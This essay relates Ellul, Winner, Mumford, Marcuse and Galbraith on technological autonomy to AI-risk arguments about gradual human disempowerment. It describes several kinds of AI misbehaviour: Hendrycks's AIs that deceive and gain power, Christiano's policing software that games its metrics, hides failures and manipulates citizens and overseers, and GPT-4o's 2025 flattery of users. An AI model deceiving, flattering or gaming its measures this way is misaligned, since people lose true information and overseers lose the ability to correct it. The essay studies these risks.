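For Ellul, these characteristics together made technique autonomous. He held that economics, politics and morality no longer directed it, though he did not claim that it could escape the laws of physics or biology. One of his sources was the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor, who made factory work more efficient by timing and standardising it. Taylor treated the factory as a closed organism and did not concern himself with what it made or why.

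Ellul's greatest worry was that people adjust themselves to technique. Manufacturers found that dough did not work well in baking machines, so they altered the bread, and their success came to depend on customers' tastes changing too. A test pilot gave up flying because his wife's tears of relief whenever he came home made him think about accidents. Ellul concluded that the ideal pilot must be calm, settled and without too much initiative, and that "no technique is possible when men are free".

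Ellul's strongest statement of autonomy, that neither economic nor political evolution conditions technical progress, conflicts with his account of the atom, where he calls the state "certainly the deciding factor in atomic research". He had an answer of a kind, which was that a state achieves nothing when it intervenes for sentimental or theoretical reasons, and that when it succeeds, it does so by political technique, so two techniques have merely combined. This answer rules out every possible counterexample, because if winning a war counts as a technical aim, no political decision could show that politics steers technology.

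Ellul later qualified the claim in *The Technological System* (1980, first published in French in 1977), arguing that technology had gone beyond being the main influence on society and had become a system. He illustrated the change with factories. In older factories, each workshop had its own machines and a stock of unfinished goods, so a breakdown in one hardly affected the rest. In newer ones, material flows continuously through a few enormous machines and computers send the necessary information to a single control room, so a local fault can stop the whole factory.

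The later book also divides the characteristics differently. Autonomy, unity and universality describe what technology is like at any moment, while self-augmentation, automatism, acceleration and the lack of any final purpose describe how it progresses. Ellul added that the system lacks feedback, meaning it has no built-in way to correct its own errors. He now said plainly that no technology can develop outside a given economic, political and intellectual context, and that many laboratory discoveries come to nothing. Yet *Technique and Control* (Elwell, 2026) quotes a passage from the same book in which technology "maps its own route". The statements are compatible if society decides which inventions take hold but not the overall direction of technology. That claim is more plausible and less alarming than the one Ellul made in 1954.

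Elwell argues that Ellul tends to understate the contribution of governments and businesses. Elwell gives the computer as an example. Military demand for accurate artillery calculations in the Second World War led to one of the first electronic computers, and the American defence department later built the network that became the internet.

### The two arguments side by side

| | Ellul | Kulveit and colleagues |
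|---|---|---|
| What drives change | Techniques create new problems and new combinations, and people trust efficiency | Competition, the ease of copying AI, laws that make human labour dearer, and expectations of automation |
| What is selected | The method with the best measured result | Firms, states and ideas that manage with less human participation |
| What role people keep | They operate, watch and repair, after training that fits them to the work | Possibly none that institutions need |
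| What could stop it | The collapse of the society, or perhaps enough individuals taking a stand | Limits and taxes on AI, human oversight and agreements between states, mostly as stopgaps |

After describing the characteristics of technique, Ellul devoted a chapter each to the economy, the state and what he called human techniques, which are methods for shaping people, such as education, propaganda, sport and entertainment. These subjects closely match the economy, states and culture of the 2025 paper. Both works also argue that the three fields affect one another, so the other two hinder reform in any one of them.

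The two accounts resemble each other less in content than in their headings. In the economy, Ellul expected capital to become concentrated and central planning to take over. In his foreword to the English edition, the American sociologist Robert Merton summarised Ellul's view that beyond a certain level of technique, there is no effective alternative to planning. Kulveit and colleagues describe nearly the opposite, an unplanned economy of competing firms that gradually stops serving human customers. Ellul also thought that an efficient economy had no room for idlers, and that the police would have to develop methods of putting them to work. In the 2025 account, people are idle because employers no longer want them.

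Ellul's chapters on the state come closer to "Gradual Disempowerment". He wrote about conflict between politicians and technicians, and about democratic institutions that survive while experts make the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues similarly imagine elections continuing after AI systems have taken over drafting laws. Ellul's account of discreet police surveillance would also fit in their paper. Merton reads Ellul as arguing that dictatorships use technique so effectively that democracies must imitate them or fall behind. However, Ellul's state wants its citizens to work hard and believe in what they are doing, whereas a state funded by taxes from AI companies could leave its citizens alone.

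The same difference separates Ellul's account of human techniques from Kulveit and colleagues' account of culture. Ellul describes a man who comes home from a job that makes no sense to him and goes to the cinema, where he can be a hero for an hour or two. The English edition of *The Technological Society* calls amusement a spontaneous response to what the crowd needs, whereas propagandists calculate their effects. Both help people to carry on working. Elwell finds the same idea in the later book, where entertainment makes up for dull work and nervous strain. Kulveit and colleagues fear that ideas will spread among AI systems without anyone needing to believe them. If propaganda exists because the system depends on human effort, it loses that purpose once machines supply the effort, although a government might still use it to prevent revolt.

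### Adapted people and unnecessary people

These contrasts rest on a disagreement about whether people remain necessary. Ellul wrote that "human beings are, indeed, always necessary", but added that anyone could do the job with the right training. He foresaw a good deal of automation, in which workers would only watch and mend machines, tabulating machines would replace clerks, and the "electronic brain" would before long reach "an intellectual power of which man is incapable". He repeated the technicians' complaint that human error sent one telephone call in ten to a wrong number. But he expected people to be moved to other tasks. Capitalism would make displaced workers wait for new jobs to appear, and socialism would retrain them or send them to another region. He objected to both because they treat a person as a package.

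By 1977 Ellul took the idea of redundant humans even less seriously. In *The Technological System* he ridicules writers who present the machine as a perfect substitute for man, and calls it infantile to talk of machines that live and think. So the older Ellul would probably have rejected the central premise of *Gradual Disempowerment*, that AI could replace people in almost every role.

A deeper conflict is that Kulveit and colleagues treat the need for human labour as a protection, whereas Ellul thought it was a danger. He thought that because technique can't do without people, managers, teachers and propagandists work to change them until they fit. A society that did not need its members would at least have no reason to change their characters.

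Ellul and the 2025 paper can both be partly right, because an employer may be able to replace any one worker but not all of them at once. A single assembly-line worker has little influence and must adapt, as Ellul said. A union that calls everyone out on strike has a great deal of influence, which Ellul hardly considers. AI that could do the whole job would remove that collective leverage as well. On this reading, Ellul describes the position of individuals before full automation, and the 2025 paper describes what they would lose next. His evidence that people adapt is therefore not evidence that they will become unnecessary.

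### Whether Ellul has a mechanism

Critics have long suspected that Ellul names a tendency and then treats the name as its cause. His English translator, John Wilkinson, came close to admitting this. He compared the book to Hegel's philosophy and said that it showed technique developing "without offering causal mechanisms". He defended this by saying that modern physics often uses equations that contain no mechanism. The defence is weak because those equations, unlike Ellul's laws, predict measurable quantities.

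Ellul writes that technique demands, refuses and tolerates, as though it were a person. Heystee rewrites many such sentences so that people perform the actions, and says that Ellul never meant technique to have a separate existence. Most of Ellul's argument still holds after this rewriting, which counts in its favour. *In and Out of Control* reads Ellul more generously, crediting him with a naturalistic account of the conditions under which technique displaces other values, whereas Heidegger's account goes beyond anything observable.

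At least two causes are clear in Ellul's text. New techniques cause trouble that only further techniques can repair, as with the kitchen waste, and people who refuse an effective technique lose to people who use it. Neither cause is enough to support his conclusion. The need for repairs explains why there is always more to do, but not why people can't prevent the damage. Competition explains why armies copy each other's weapons, but it explains little in fields without rivals, such as the household, which a family can run inefficiently for decades.

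Ellul explains such cases by appealing to belief. He says that technique destroyed people's sense of the sacred and that they transferred it to technique itself, so anyone who criticises technique feels like a heretic. This may well describe the excitement over Sputnik, which he cites, but beliefs change, and a process that depends on admiration could slow when the admiration fades. The political scientist Allan Dafoe later explained technological change mainly by military and economic competition, an explanation that doesn't require everyone to admire the result.

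Another way to support Ellul is to treat technology as a system that refers mainly to itself. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann described modern society as made up of such systems. Judges, for example, decide what is legal by looking at existing law, and an outside body can settle a legal question only by changing the law. Lovasz (2023), in *Niklas Luhmann and Jacques Ellul on the Autonomy of Technology*, extends the idea to technology, which he regards as autonomous from human beings and from society's other systems. This fits Ellul's claim that the previous technical situation determines the next one.

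Luhmann's idea of self-reference fits less well with the rest of Ellul's theory. Luhmann treats law, politics and the economy as autonomous too, so technology cannot simply determine them, whereas Ellul says it does. Self-reference also doesn't explain why technology should always move towards efficiency, since law refers to itself but can become either harsher or milder.

### Natural selection

Selection does offer an explanation of direction. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, set it out in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that competition between companies and between armed forces will favour AI systems that replace people, deceive others and gain power, whatever their makers would prefer. Evolution is not limited to living things, in his view. It needs only the three conditions that the biologist Richard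 Lewontin formulated in 1970:

- Variation: the individuals differ from one another.
- Retention: later individuals resemble earlier ones.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

AI systems could meet all three conditions for natural selection. Companies build many different systems, develop new versions from old ones, and see customers adopt some far more widely than others. Hendrycks concluded that selfish traits would tend to spread, because a system that secures its own continued use will outlast one that readily gives way to people. He did not consider this inevitable, and recommended designing AI systems' goals carefully, limiting what the systems may do, and building institutions that encourage cooperation.

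Individual techniques also meet the conditions for natural selection. There are many ways to weave cloth, apprentices and engineers pass them on, and those that save money spread. Ellul's irreversibility is an extreme form of retention, since useful methods almost never vanish. But technique as a whole has no rivals to outcompete and no offspring to resemble it, because there is only one of it, so when Ellul says that the whole evolves, he can't mean by natural selection.

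The other characteristics Ellul attributes to technique are also hard to reconcile with selection. Selection works on variants that can succeed or fail separately, but under monism techniques can't be separated. Universalism reduces variation, because every port and factory comes to follow the same standards. One could treat whole societies as the competing units, as when the iron pot meets the earthenware pot. But there are few societies, they change slowly, and the losers usually copy the winners' methods instead of disappearing. Competition between countries would then explain why technique spread across the world, but not why it should keep growing once every country had it.

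If selection drives the process, people can weaken it by reducing competition, for instance through a treaty that all the rivals keep, or by changing what success requires. Ellul would expect little from either. On his account, a world government with no competitors would still have polluted rivers to clean and a bureaucracy to make efficient, so technique would keep growing. The selection account is easier to test. It predicts that unpopular but efficient methods should spread more slowly where rivals disappear, as when a firm gains a secure monopoly, and Ellul's theory gives no reason to expect that.

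Hendrycks's three conditions don't determine which traits spread, because that also depends on who does the selecting. Farmers have bred animals under all three for thousands of years, and the animals have mostly become docile. If buyers and regulators reliably reject AI systems that deceive them, selection will favour honest ones, so his conclusion also requires that competitive pressure overwhelm this preference or that people fail to detect the deception. Ellul argues that people don't object because schooling and work have taught them to value results, which could support Hendrycks's argument.

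### Whether technology is already out of control

Heystee uses Ellul to criticise people who warn about rogue AI, especially the Center for AI Safety and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) considers machines that could outwit humanity. Heystee calls something out of control if it acts against human interests or purposes and there is no obvious way to bring it back in line with them. He argues that technology already meets this definition, because society is organised around efficiency rather than ends people have deliberately chosen.

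Heystee says that Bostrom looks for a particular machine that engineers might confine or switch off, but technique is present in every office and school. Bostrom also assumes that people can still steer AI towards its benefits, and places the danger in the future. Heystee doesn't dismiss Bostrom's scenario, and is willing to defer to experts on how likely it is. He also avoids the word "rogue" because it suggests an enemy, while people educated in a technological society mostly want what efficient methods give them and so feel no conflict.

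The complaint about looking for a single machine does not apply to Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument does not require any particular system to misbehave. On whether AI development can be steered, Heystee follows Ellul and says that technical problems drive it. Image recognition and language software, for example, met the need to process ever more data, and he thinks this need matters more than idle curiosity or financial incentives. But firms gather much of that data to sell advertising and other services, so the need to process it is partly financial. He thinks *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks and two colleagues, confirms his view. The paper warns that competition may lead developers to neglect safety. But this warning is evidence of pressure between rivals, which a treaty or a law could reduce.

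His claim that control has already been lost needs examples of people who tried to redirect a technology and could not. He shows instead that people usually choose the efficient option, which they would also do if they were free and liked the results. In a footnote he accepts, following Ellul, that individuals could change the direction of society if enough of them took a stand. Kulveit and colleagues could agree that this is true now, but they fear a later stage in which taking a stand would no longer work because strikers, voters and soldiers would have nothing left to withhold.

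## Technological drift and the pursuit of measurable goals

Ellul's argument depends on people picking the most efficient method nearly every time. Winner's idea of technological drift requires only that people don't know, and seldom ask, what else will follow from their choices, whatever their reasons for making them.

His best example comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Lapps, reindeer herders in Finland. In the 1960s a schoolteacher began to take a snowmobile on fishing trips. Herders soon bought snowmobiles too, because the machines let them complete the annual roundup in a single operation. They stopped spending the winter close to their animals, and tame reindeer became wild again. Herds shrank, possibly because being chased by snowmobiles put too much strain on pregnant females. Families also needed cash for the machines and their upkeep, and many had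 to sell their reindeer and give up herding, so a highly egalitarian society very quickly became unequal.

The herders were right that the snowmobile would make their work faster. But nobody had chosen its other effects, and no family could undo them by going back to dogsleds and skis, because only organised groups of herders on snowmobiles could now catch the half-wild reindeer.

### How planned steps make an unplanned whole

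Drift is this process across a whole society. Engineers and firms develop each technology for a few narrow purposes. The technologies then affect one another in ways no one anticipated, and people adjust to results they did not choose. Winner preferred "drift" to "determinism" because nothing fixes where the process will end. For example, an owner chooses to build a supertanker and designers choose its shape, but if the ship is badly built and breaks up, spreading oil along a coast, it makes little sense to say that the public chose the spill.

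Robert Merton, who later wrote the foreword to Ellul's book, had analysed such surprises in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936). Mica's *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (2015) lists the causes Merton gave. People may lack knowledge, partly because events are complex, or they may make a mistake. They may want a result so urgently that they ignore its other effects, as the herders arguably did. Their basic values may require an act regardless of its effects. Finally, a public prediction can change behaviour in ways that make the prediction false. Merton thought this had happened to Marx, whose forecast of growing misery encouraged workers to organise and so slowed the trend. A warning about drift might likewise prompt people to prevent it.

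Winner doesn't credit Merton in his discussion of drift. He treats unintended consequences as an ancient idea and quotes Solon, the Athenian lawgiver, on the danger in all action. Merton himself said that nearly every social thinker had touched on the problem. His paper may have undergone what he called "obliteration by incorporation". Muller explains in *A Mertonian Toolkit* that this happens when a field absorbs an idea so completely that people stop naming its author.

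Merton's causes explain why an action has unexpected results, but not why people put up with them. Winner's explanation for that is partly political. In the usual American theory of democracy, people who share an interest organise to defend it. But they can't organise against a harm they don't know is coming, and once it has arrived they can only ask for compensation or a larger share of the benefits.

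The British scholar David Collingridge gave the problem its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. When cars were new, for example, a British royal commission thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads. When people later worried about exhaust fumes and traffic, they had already built suburbs that depended on cars. Because Collingridge expected prediction to keep failing, he recommended technologies whose faults people can discover quickly and correct cheaply.

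Winner was less willing to blame ignorance. Cities could have foreseen the growth of noise and limited it before it damaged anyone's health. He argued that people know a new technology will do more than its makers plan, and that they count on this. He called this hidden part of a plan its "unintention". People hope for pleasant surprises and accept the unpleasant ones as a necessary part of progress, so hardly anyone plans to prevent them. American children had watched television for almost thirty years before its effects on them became a respectable subject for research. Winner later called this attitude "technological somnambulism". According to Hess's *Power, Ideology, and Technological Determinism* (2015), he meant that people sleepwalk through changes to the conditions of their own lives.

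The idea of technological drift always fit some technologies better than others. Drug regulators in rich countries require evidence of safety before a medicine goes on sale, and since 1970 American federal agencies have had to study the environmental effects of their major projects. Congress also founded the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to warn it about new technologies, but closed it in 1995.

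### What a technology requires

Some changes are necessary to use a technology at all. A car is useless without roads, fuel and mechanics, and heart transplants created a shortage of donor hearts. Winner calls this pressure the technological imperative. Anyone who chooses a means to get a result must also supply whatever that means requires, often without knowing beforehand what that will be, which Winner compares to having a child.

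Winner sees the same logic in the industrial revolution. Drawing on the historian David Landes, he describes how textile machines needed steam engines, which in turn needed coal and iron. This resembles Ellul's story of the looms, but Winner makes it clearer that the necessity is conditional, because people who gave up the goal wouldn't have to supply the means.

He replies that some goals are hard to give up. Once homes and workplaces run on electricity, refusing to build power stations looks like madness, so a practical requirement becomes a moral one. But electricity also shows how flexible such requirements can be. Americans used scarcely more of it in 2020 than in 2007, although their economy had grown, because heavy industry shrank and better lights and appliances provided the light and cooling people needed with less power.

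### Ends that change to fit the means

Winner uses the term "reverse adaptation" for people adjusting what they want to suit the tools they have, although they usually assume that they decide what they want first and then look for a tool. The wish to get around becomes a wish for a car, and the wish to talk to distant friends becomes a need for the telephone network. His mildest example is the fashion for speed-reading courses. Efficiency makes sense on an assembly line, but someone who judges reading by words per minute has forgotten that a reader may have good reasons to go slowly.

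Measurement strengthens the adjustment because a test measures some things and misses others. American universities relied on the College Board's computer-marked multiple-choice exams. Pupils spent much of their last school year practising for them, and by the 1970s teachers feared that writing skills were declining because the exams didn't test writing. One official of the testing organisation said teachers had warned that schools would not value writing unless the College Board required it.

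Large organisations can also reshape the goals they are supposed to serve. Winner observed that after the moon landings, NASA's leaders proposed one new project after another, always with the same basic argument that the country should not break up such a capable team. Power companies spent millions advertising appliances that used a lot of electricity while warning of an energy crisis. He also describes firms that control their markets, regulators that serve the industries they regulate, and defence officials who discover a "gap" whenever Congress loses interest in new weapons.

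Winner presented all this as a hypothesis and did not test it. His own examples include organisations that did not fully get their way. Congress stopped paying for the American supersonic airliner in 1971, and a treaty with the Soviet Union restricted missile defences the following year. NASA got its space shuttle, but its share of federal spending fell from over 4 per cent in the mid-1960s to about 1 per cent a decade later. Organisations do try to reshape public goals to ensure their own survival, but an elected legislature can still refuse them.

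### Wiener and the purpose put into a machine

A machine can also undermine its owner's goals even if those goals never change. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that people may be unable to correct a machine even though they built it. He pointed to checkers programs that learned from past games and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. The programmers knew how the programs worked in general but not the purpose of a particular move.

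Wiener worried most about speed. People may understand a machine's reasoning only after it has finished the job, when criticism is useless. An off switch isn't enough, because the owner may not know when to use it. Wiener compared this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but send back no sense of position, so he can't stand up. An owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum output may be bankrupted by unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learned strategy from war games could win on points while destroying the country it was defending.

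Wiener concluded that anyone who uses a machine too fast to interrupt should be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. The factory owner in his example wants to make money throughout, but gives the machine the wrong instruction. Wiener explicitly linked his argument to Butler's prediction of machine dominance, which he thought such machines brought nearer.

### Goals that are easy to measure

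*What failure looks like* extends this problem from one factory to a whole society. Christiano begins with a voter called Bob. Anyone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many forms of persuasion and keep whatever works, because it is easy to find out how he votes. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, since nobody can score the answer next week. Christiano gives several such pairs:

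| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them find out what is true |
| Making them feel less uncertain | Adding to their knowledge |
| Raising the satisfaction they report | Helping them live a good life |
| Lowering the number of reported crimes | Preventing crime |
| Increasing their wealth on paper | Increasing their real control over resources |

People already find it easier to pursue goals they can measure. Machine learning, which improves a system by trying huge numbers of variations and keeping those that score well, would widen the gap. Society would then make rapid progress on whatever it could score, and human deliberation would have less and less influence on the future.

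Institutions would try to direct this power using proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what people want. Profit is a fair proxy for a company's value to its customers as long as the easiest way to earn money is to sell something useful. Christiano expects that powerful AI would eventually find it easier to profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors might own increasingly valuable shares and try to use the proceeds to change the world, while their AI advisers merely persuaded them that they were succeeding. Laws could increasingly appear to solve problems without solving them. The second part of his essay is about AI systems that seek influence for themselves, but the argument in the first part does not depend on them.

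The claim depends on the right-hand column remaining hard for machines. If an AI could learn what Bob would conclude after careful thought as easily as it learned to persuade him, the gap would close. Today's chatbots often give useful help with questions that have no obvious score, which is some evidence against Christiano's claim. But developers train them partly on people's ratings, which measure only whether someone liked an answer.

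### One police force in both accounts

Reported crime, which is on Christiano's list, is a misleading proxy for actual crime. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and half the victims report them, so police record 500. If officers prevent 100 burglaries, the recorded figure falls to 450. If reporting instead becomes so tedious that only 40 per cent of victims do it, the figure falls to 400, even though there are as many burglaries as before.

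In Christiano's account, residents want to be safe, and the city gives its policing software two targets: to reduce recorded crime and to make people feel secure. At first the software sends patrols to the right streets, and both figures improve because the city is safer. Once the easy improvements run out, the software tries other changes and keeps the ones that improve the figures. It doesn't need to intend any deceit. It might keep a longer online form for reporting crime, for example, simply because recorded crime fell when the form was introduced. Councillors notice and add an independent survey of victims, but the software finds ways to influence that too. Eventually checking the survey becomes so complicated that the council hands the job to AI as well, with another measurable target. *What failure looks like* predicts that residents will end up still wanting to be safe and wrongly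 believing that they are, because police hide their failures, suppress complaints and manipulate citizens.

Winner's ideas suggest a different story about the same city. The police buy a database that works only if officers sort every incident into a standard category. Officers learn which incidents count towards promotion. Newspapers print the figures, candidates for mayor promise to lower them, and families use them to choose where to live. The database has no category for an officer who knows every shopkeeper by name, or for a street where an old woman can ask a stranger for help, so people gradually stop discussing such things. After twenty years, residents use "safe" to mean a low crime rate. This can happen even if the rate is accurate and nobody has lied.

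Whether a measure ends up too high or too low depends on who gains from it. Christiano's software lowers the crime figure because the city rewards it for doing so. On Winner's account, the figure could also be too high. He names crime in the streets as a favourite threat for organisations that want to grow, and a police chief asking for a larger budget has little reason to show that burglary is disappearing.

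### Which change is harder to notice

Christiano's residents would be furious if someone showed them what was really happening. Any honest source of information, such as a survey the software can't reach or a journalist who interviews victims, could serve as a practical test by exposing the gap between the number and what people want. But powerful systems would be working against every such source.

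The same test detects no loss in Winner's city. Its residents know the facts and are content, because their idea of safety has moved closer to what is measured. They would notice a loss only if they compared their present wishes with what they or their parents once wanted, and few people keep a record of that. The teachers who complained about writing could see the decline because they remembered an older standard. Once they retired, pupils who had never written an essay would have had little reason to miss essay writing.

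However, a change in what people want isn't always a loss. The Skolt families who took up washing machines and telephones may simply have learned that life was easier with them. Winner accepts that such needs are genuine, even the craving for an automatic garage door. He objects that the companies selling the product have also produced the wish for it. He concedes that people's needs have always depended on what was available, but thinks modern firms stimulate them far more deliberately. Historians can look for evidence of this, such as spending on advertising, but that evidence doesn't show what people would otherwise have wanted.

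The change Winner describes is therefore harder to detect than Christiano's, since even perfect information would not reveal it. It would also make Christiano's harder to detect, because people who equate safety with the crime rate have no reason to pay for a second survey. The two accounts overlap, because the machines Christiano describes manipulate people, and manipulation could change what people value as well as what they believe.

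### Do societies correct their measures?

One objection is that people notice when a measure goes wrong and fix it. In the 1950s the American mathematician George Dantzig used his new method for solving optimisation problems to plan his own diet, and the computer's solution included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next solution included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts he stopped using the method for his diet. In 2014 inspectors found that police forces in England and Wales were failing to record about a fifth of the crimes that victims reported. The forces then improved their records, although this made crime appear to rise.

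Christiano agrees that such repairs will work for a while, but he expects them to fail once the system is too complex for people to understand and millions of AI systems are pursuing goals that a reform would obstruct. A state that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he compared this to delegating work to 100 billion employees who are collectively far more powerful than the people who hired them. Almost everyone doing anything in the world would then oppose a return to the old arrangement. The Skolt herders couldn't go back because the reindeer had changed, but the reindeer weren't trying to stop them.

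Dantzig's case was also unusually easy. The computer only gave advice, the mistake was ridiculous, and Dantzig, who had set the goal, would have had to drink the vinegar himself. A replacement measure often has faults of its own. In 2005 the College Board answered the teachers' old complaint by making an essay compulsory in its main exam, the SAT. Les Perelman, who taught writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, soon found that longer essays earned higher marks and that factual errors hardly mattered. The board made the essay optional in 2016 and dropped it for most pupils in 2021.

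These replies show that correction is hard, but not that it must eventually fail. Christiano's prediction holds only if the systems that distort measures improve faster than the systems that check them, and his essay doesn't estimate how fast either will improve. A council could use AI to find unrecorded burglaries as well as to reduce the number recorded. The outcome would depend on whether the council could tell when the checking system was working.

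### Signs in 2025 and 2026

The sceptic can also ask why the slow failure isn't already visible, given how widely companies use machine learning. One small instance came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users found that it flattered them excessively and praised bad ideas. OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other signals that had limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company's measurements looked good, so it released the update. It withdrew the update within days.

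Both sides can cite this case. A measure of approval had diverged from what people wanted, as Christiano would expect, and the company preferred its figures to its testers' judgement. But the public noticed and OpenAI reversed the change, much as Dantzig gave up on vinegar. The flattery was crude, so the episode is weak evidence of whether people would notice subtler flattery.

*Who's in Charge?*, the 2026 study of how people use AI assistants, offers better evidence on that point. It examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand were severe cases, but these became more common over time, and users rated the potentially harmful conversations higher than others. A company that trained its assistant to win good ratings would therefore risk producing more such conversations.

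When users seemed to have acted on an assistant's judgement in place of their own, they tended to rate the conversation poorly, so they could still see by their own standards that something had gone wrong. Users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them kept giving good ratings. These ratings come from individual conversations with one company's product and can't show whether the same thing is happening in a government or an economy. But they suggest that user satisfaction is least reliable as a warning when the assistant has changed what the user believes.

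## Is nobody in control, or a few people?

Nobody is in control of Christiano's city, where the policing software misleads the council as badly as the residents. The same software could also be used in a city where the mayor knows its figures are false and keeps it because it watches her opponents. Residents of both cities would see reassuring figures they could not challenge, but removing the mayor would help only in the second.

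The older critics disagreed about whether a few people or nobody controls a technological society. Ellul thought rulers are subject to technique like everyone else, so it matters little who they are. Mumford, Marcuse and the American economist John Kenneth Galbraith paid more attention to the people at the top, although they differed on who those people were and sometimes doubted how much they could do.

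### Mumford's megamachine

Mumford meant the word "megamachine" almost literally, since he thought its human parts were as specialised, standard and replaceable as those of any other machine. *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964) describes the idea without using the word, and traces such machines to the kings who organised thousands of men into labour gangs, armies and bureaucracies from about the fourth millennium BC. Mumford wrote that these organisations produced thousands of horsepower, centuries before anyone harnessed a horse. That would take tens of thousands of labourers, since each can keep up only about a tenth of a horsepower all day.

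This machine had a ruler. Mumford linked the machine to the belief that kings were divine, and noted in *The Myth of the Machine* that under the Third Dynasty of Ur, a period of vigorous building, every king except the founder claimed to be a god.

Its weakness was that its human parts could disobey. Villages resisted, and even the Roman Empire left them a good deal of self-government once they had paid their taxes. If one link in the chain of command failed, the whole organisation could fall apart. Mumford argued that automation had finally removed this weakness by replacing subordinates who were "still human enough to harbor purposes". Kulveit and colleagues made much the same point about soldiers and clerks 61 years later.

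Mumford concluded that the modern system has no king, although perfectly obedient machines would seem to make a king more powerful than ever. He placed authority in the system itself and held that even its managers and scientists were "trapped", because they confuse its growth with their own good and feel compelled to extend it. This is weak evidence that they aren't in control, since by Mumford's own account the pharaohs felt the same compulsion, and they certainly ruled. To show that a modern elite is trapped, he would need a case in which its members wanted to stop and couldn't.

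Mumford had a better explanation of why everyone else goes along, which is that they accept what he called a "magnificent bribe". Modern technology offers ordinary people food, transport, medical care and entertainment on a scale once reserved for a few, on condition that they want only what the system provides and take everything it offers.

### Marcuse's technological rationality

Marcuse explained how people could obey without noticing a ruler. *Some Social Implications of Modern Technology* (1941) describes a change in what it means to be reasonable. Early modern individualists thought a reasonable person judges society's rules by his own thinking and rejects those that fail. Under what Marcuse called technological rationality, a reasonable person finds the most efficient way to do what the existing organisation requires. His example is a motorist who follows the highway map, stops where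 the signs suggest and admires the view from the car park provided. All of this advice is good, so anyone who refuses it seems unreasonable.

The engineer Taylor promised that his timed and standardised factory would replace the arbitrary power of bosses with "the government of fact and law". A worker who complained about the pace then had to dispute a measurement, even though the employer had decided to measure pace. Marcuse and Ellul both saw people giving way to calculation here, but they disagreed about what lay behind it. Ellul thought calculation really did determine the decisions, while Marcuse thought it concealed somebody's interests, so that private power came to look like "the rule of rationality itself". He pointed to Nazi Germany, where a highly efficient economy served oppression and kept people short of goods, and he believed that the same techniques could also serve freedom.

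Marcuse also described how such a society absorbs its opponents. Workers could bargain with huge companies only by building huge organisations, whose officials then cared more about the organisation's success than about changing society. In *One-Dimensional Man*, he gave the example of the Caltex oil refinery at Ambès in France, where workers' delegates studied the accounts as carefully as conscientious shareholders and the unions agreed to delay wage claims when the company needed to invest. But the end of the example is awkward for his argument, because studying the accounts led the delegates to something the company wanted to hide. The managers became alarmed when the delegates took the French subsidiary's rigged accounts at face value and began to question its contracts and costs.

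By 1964 Marcuse was less sure that anyone was in charge. He wrote that domination had turned into administration, with owners becoming bureaucrats in a corporate machine and workers having no specific person to hate. Arms companies relied on the military for orders, and the military relied on the companies to learn which weapons it needed. He asked whether the rulers were the technicians or the people who depended on them, and concluded that master and servant were both caught in a vicious circle. But in the same book he argued that the "objective order of things", which people now depend on instead of a lord, is the result of domination.

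The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, in *An Ambiguous Critique of Technology*, finds two arguments in Marcuse. The first is that capitalism is at fault for bending technology to its purposes, and the second, which Feenberg places closer to Ellul, is that technical reason itself is at fault. If the first is right, workers who took over the factories could run them for better ends, but if the second is right, the problem would remain in the machines they took over.

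### Galbraith's technostructure

Galbraith gave the most specific answer. In *The New Industrial State* (1967), he argued that control of large companies had passed to what he called the technostructure, meaning everyone who brings specialised knowledge, talent or experience to group decisions. He used the example of designing a car, which requires metallurgy, chemistry, engineering, purchasing, quality control and styling. Even a genius would struggle to keep up with them all, so companies train ordinary people narrowly and deeply and combine what they know. The chief executive can't redo their work, so in practice he can reject very little of it. Galbraith also credited the moon landing to bureaucracy.

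Skidelsky's *Whatever happened to the New Industrial State?* (1996) says the technostructure mainly wanted security for itself and growth for the firm. The New Republic's *Government and the Corporations* adds that the technostructure sought enough profit to keep the company safe, not the maximum. Galbraith had earlier trusted large unions and large buyers to restrain large producers, an idea he called countervailing power. Miliband, a British Marxist who reviewed *The New Industrial State*, pointed out that Galbraith had dropped this idea and regarded the unions as a declining force.

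Later events weakened the theory. Galbraith's son recalled in Mother Jones' *Mission* (2006) that after the industrial collapse of the 1980s, people cited Bill Gates and Steve Jobs as proof that owners were back in control. He fairly objected that the decline of corporate power doesn't show that it never existed. But owners could push the specialists aside within twenty years, so the specialists had less power than Galbraith supposed. Today Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta and can overrule its engineers.

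### Rulers who no longer need people

Writers on AI are similarly divided. Chin classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and says that no single agent causes it. Kulveit and colleagues include company heads and politicians among those who lose influence. Other writers expect the powerful to keep their positions and abandon everyone else.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine set out a version of this in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays named after the "resource curse" of countries that live on oil. Once AI does the work, governments and firms no longer earn a return on what they spend on schools, roads and training, so those in power can let that spending lapse without becoming poorer. This can happen without anyone wishing the public harm. Drago and Laine also expect "pyramid replacement", in which companies first stop hiring juniors and then automate their way up the hierarchy.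 That makes it harder to claim that only ordinary people lose, since the automation would eventually reach the chief executive.

Their argument overlaps heavily with *Gradual Disempowerment*, but the agreement isn't independent evidence, because David Duvenaud, who co-wrote that paper, commented on their drafts.

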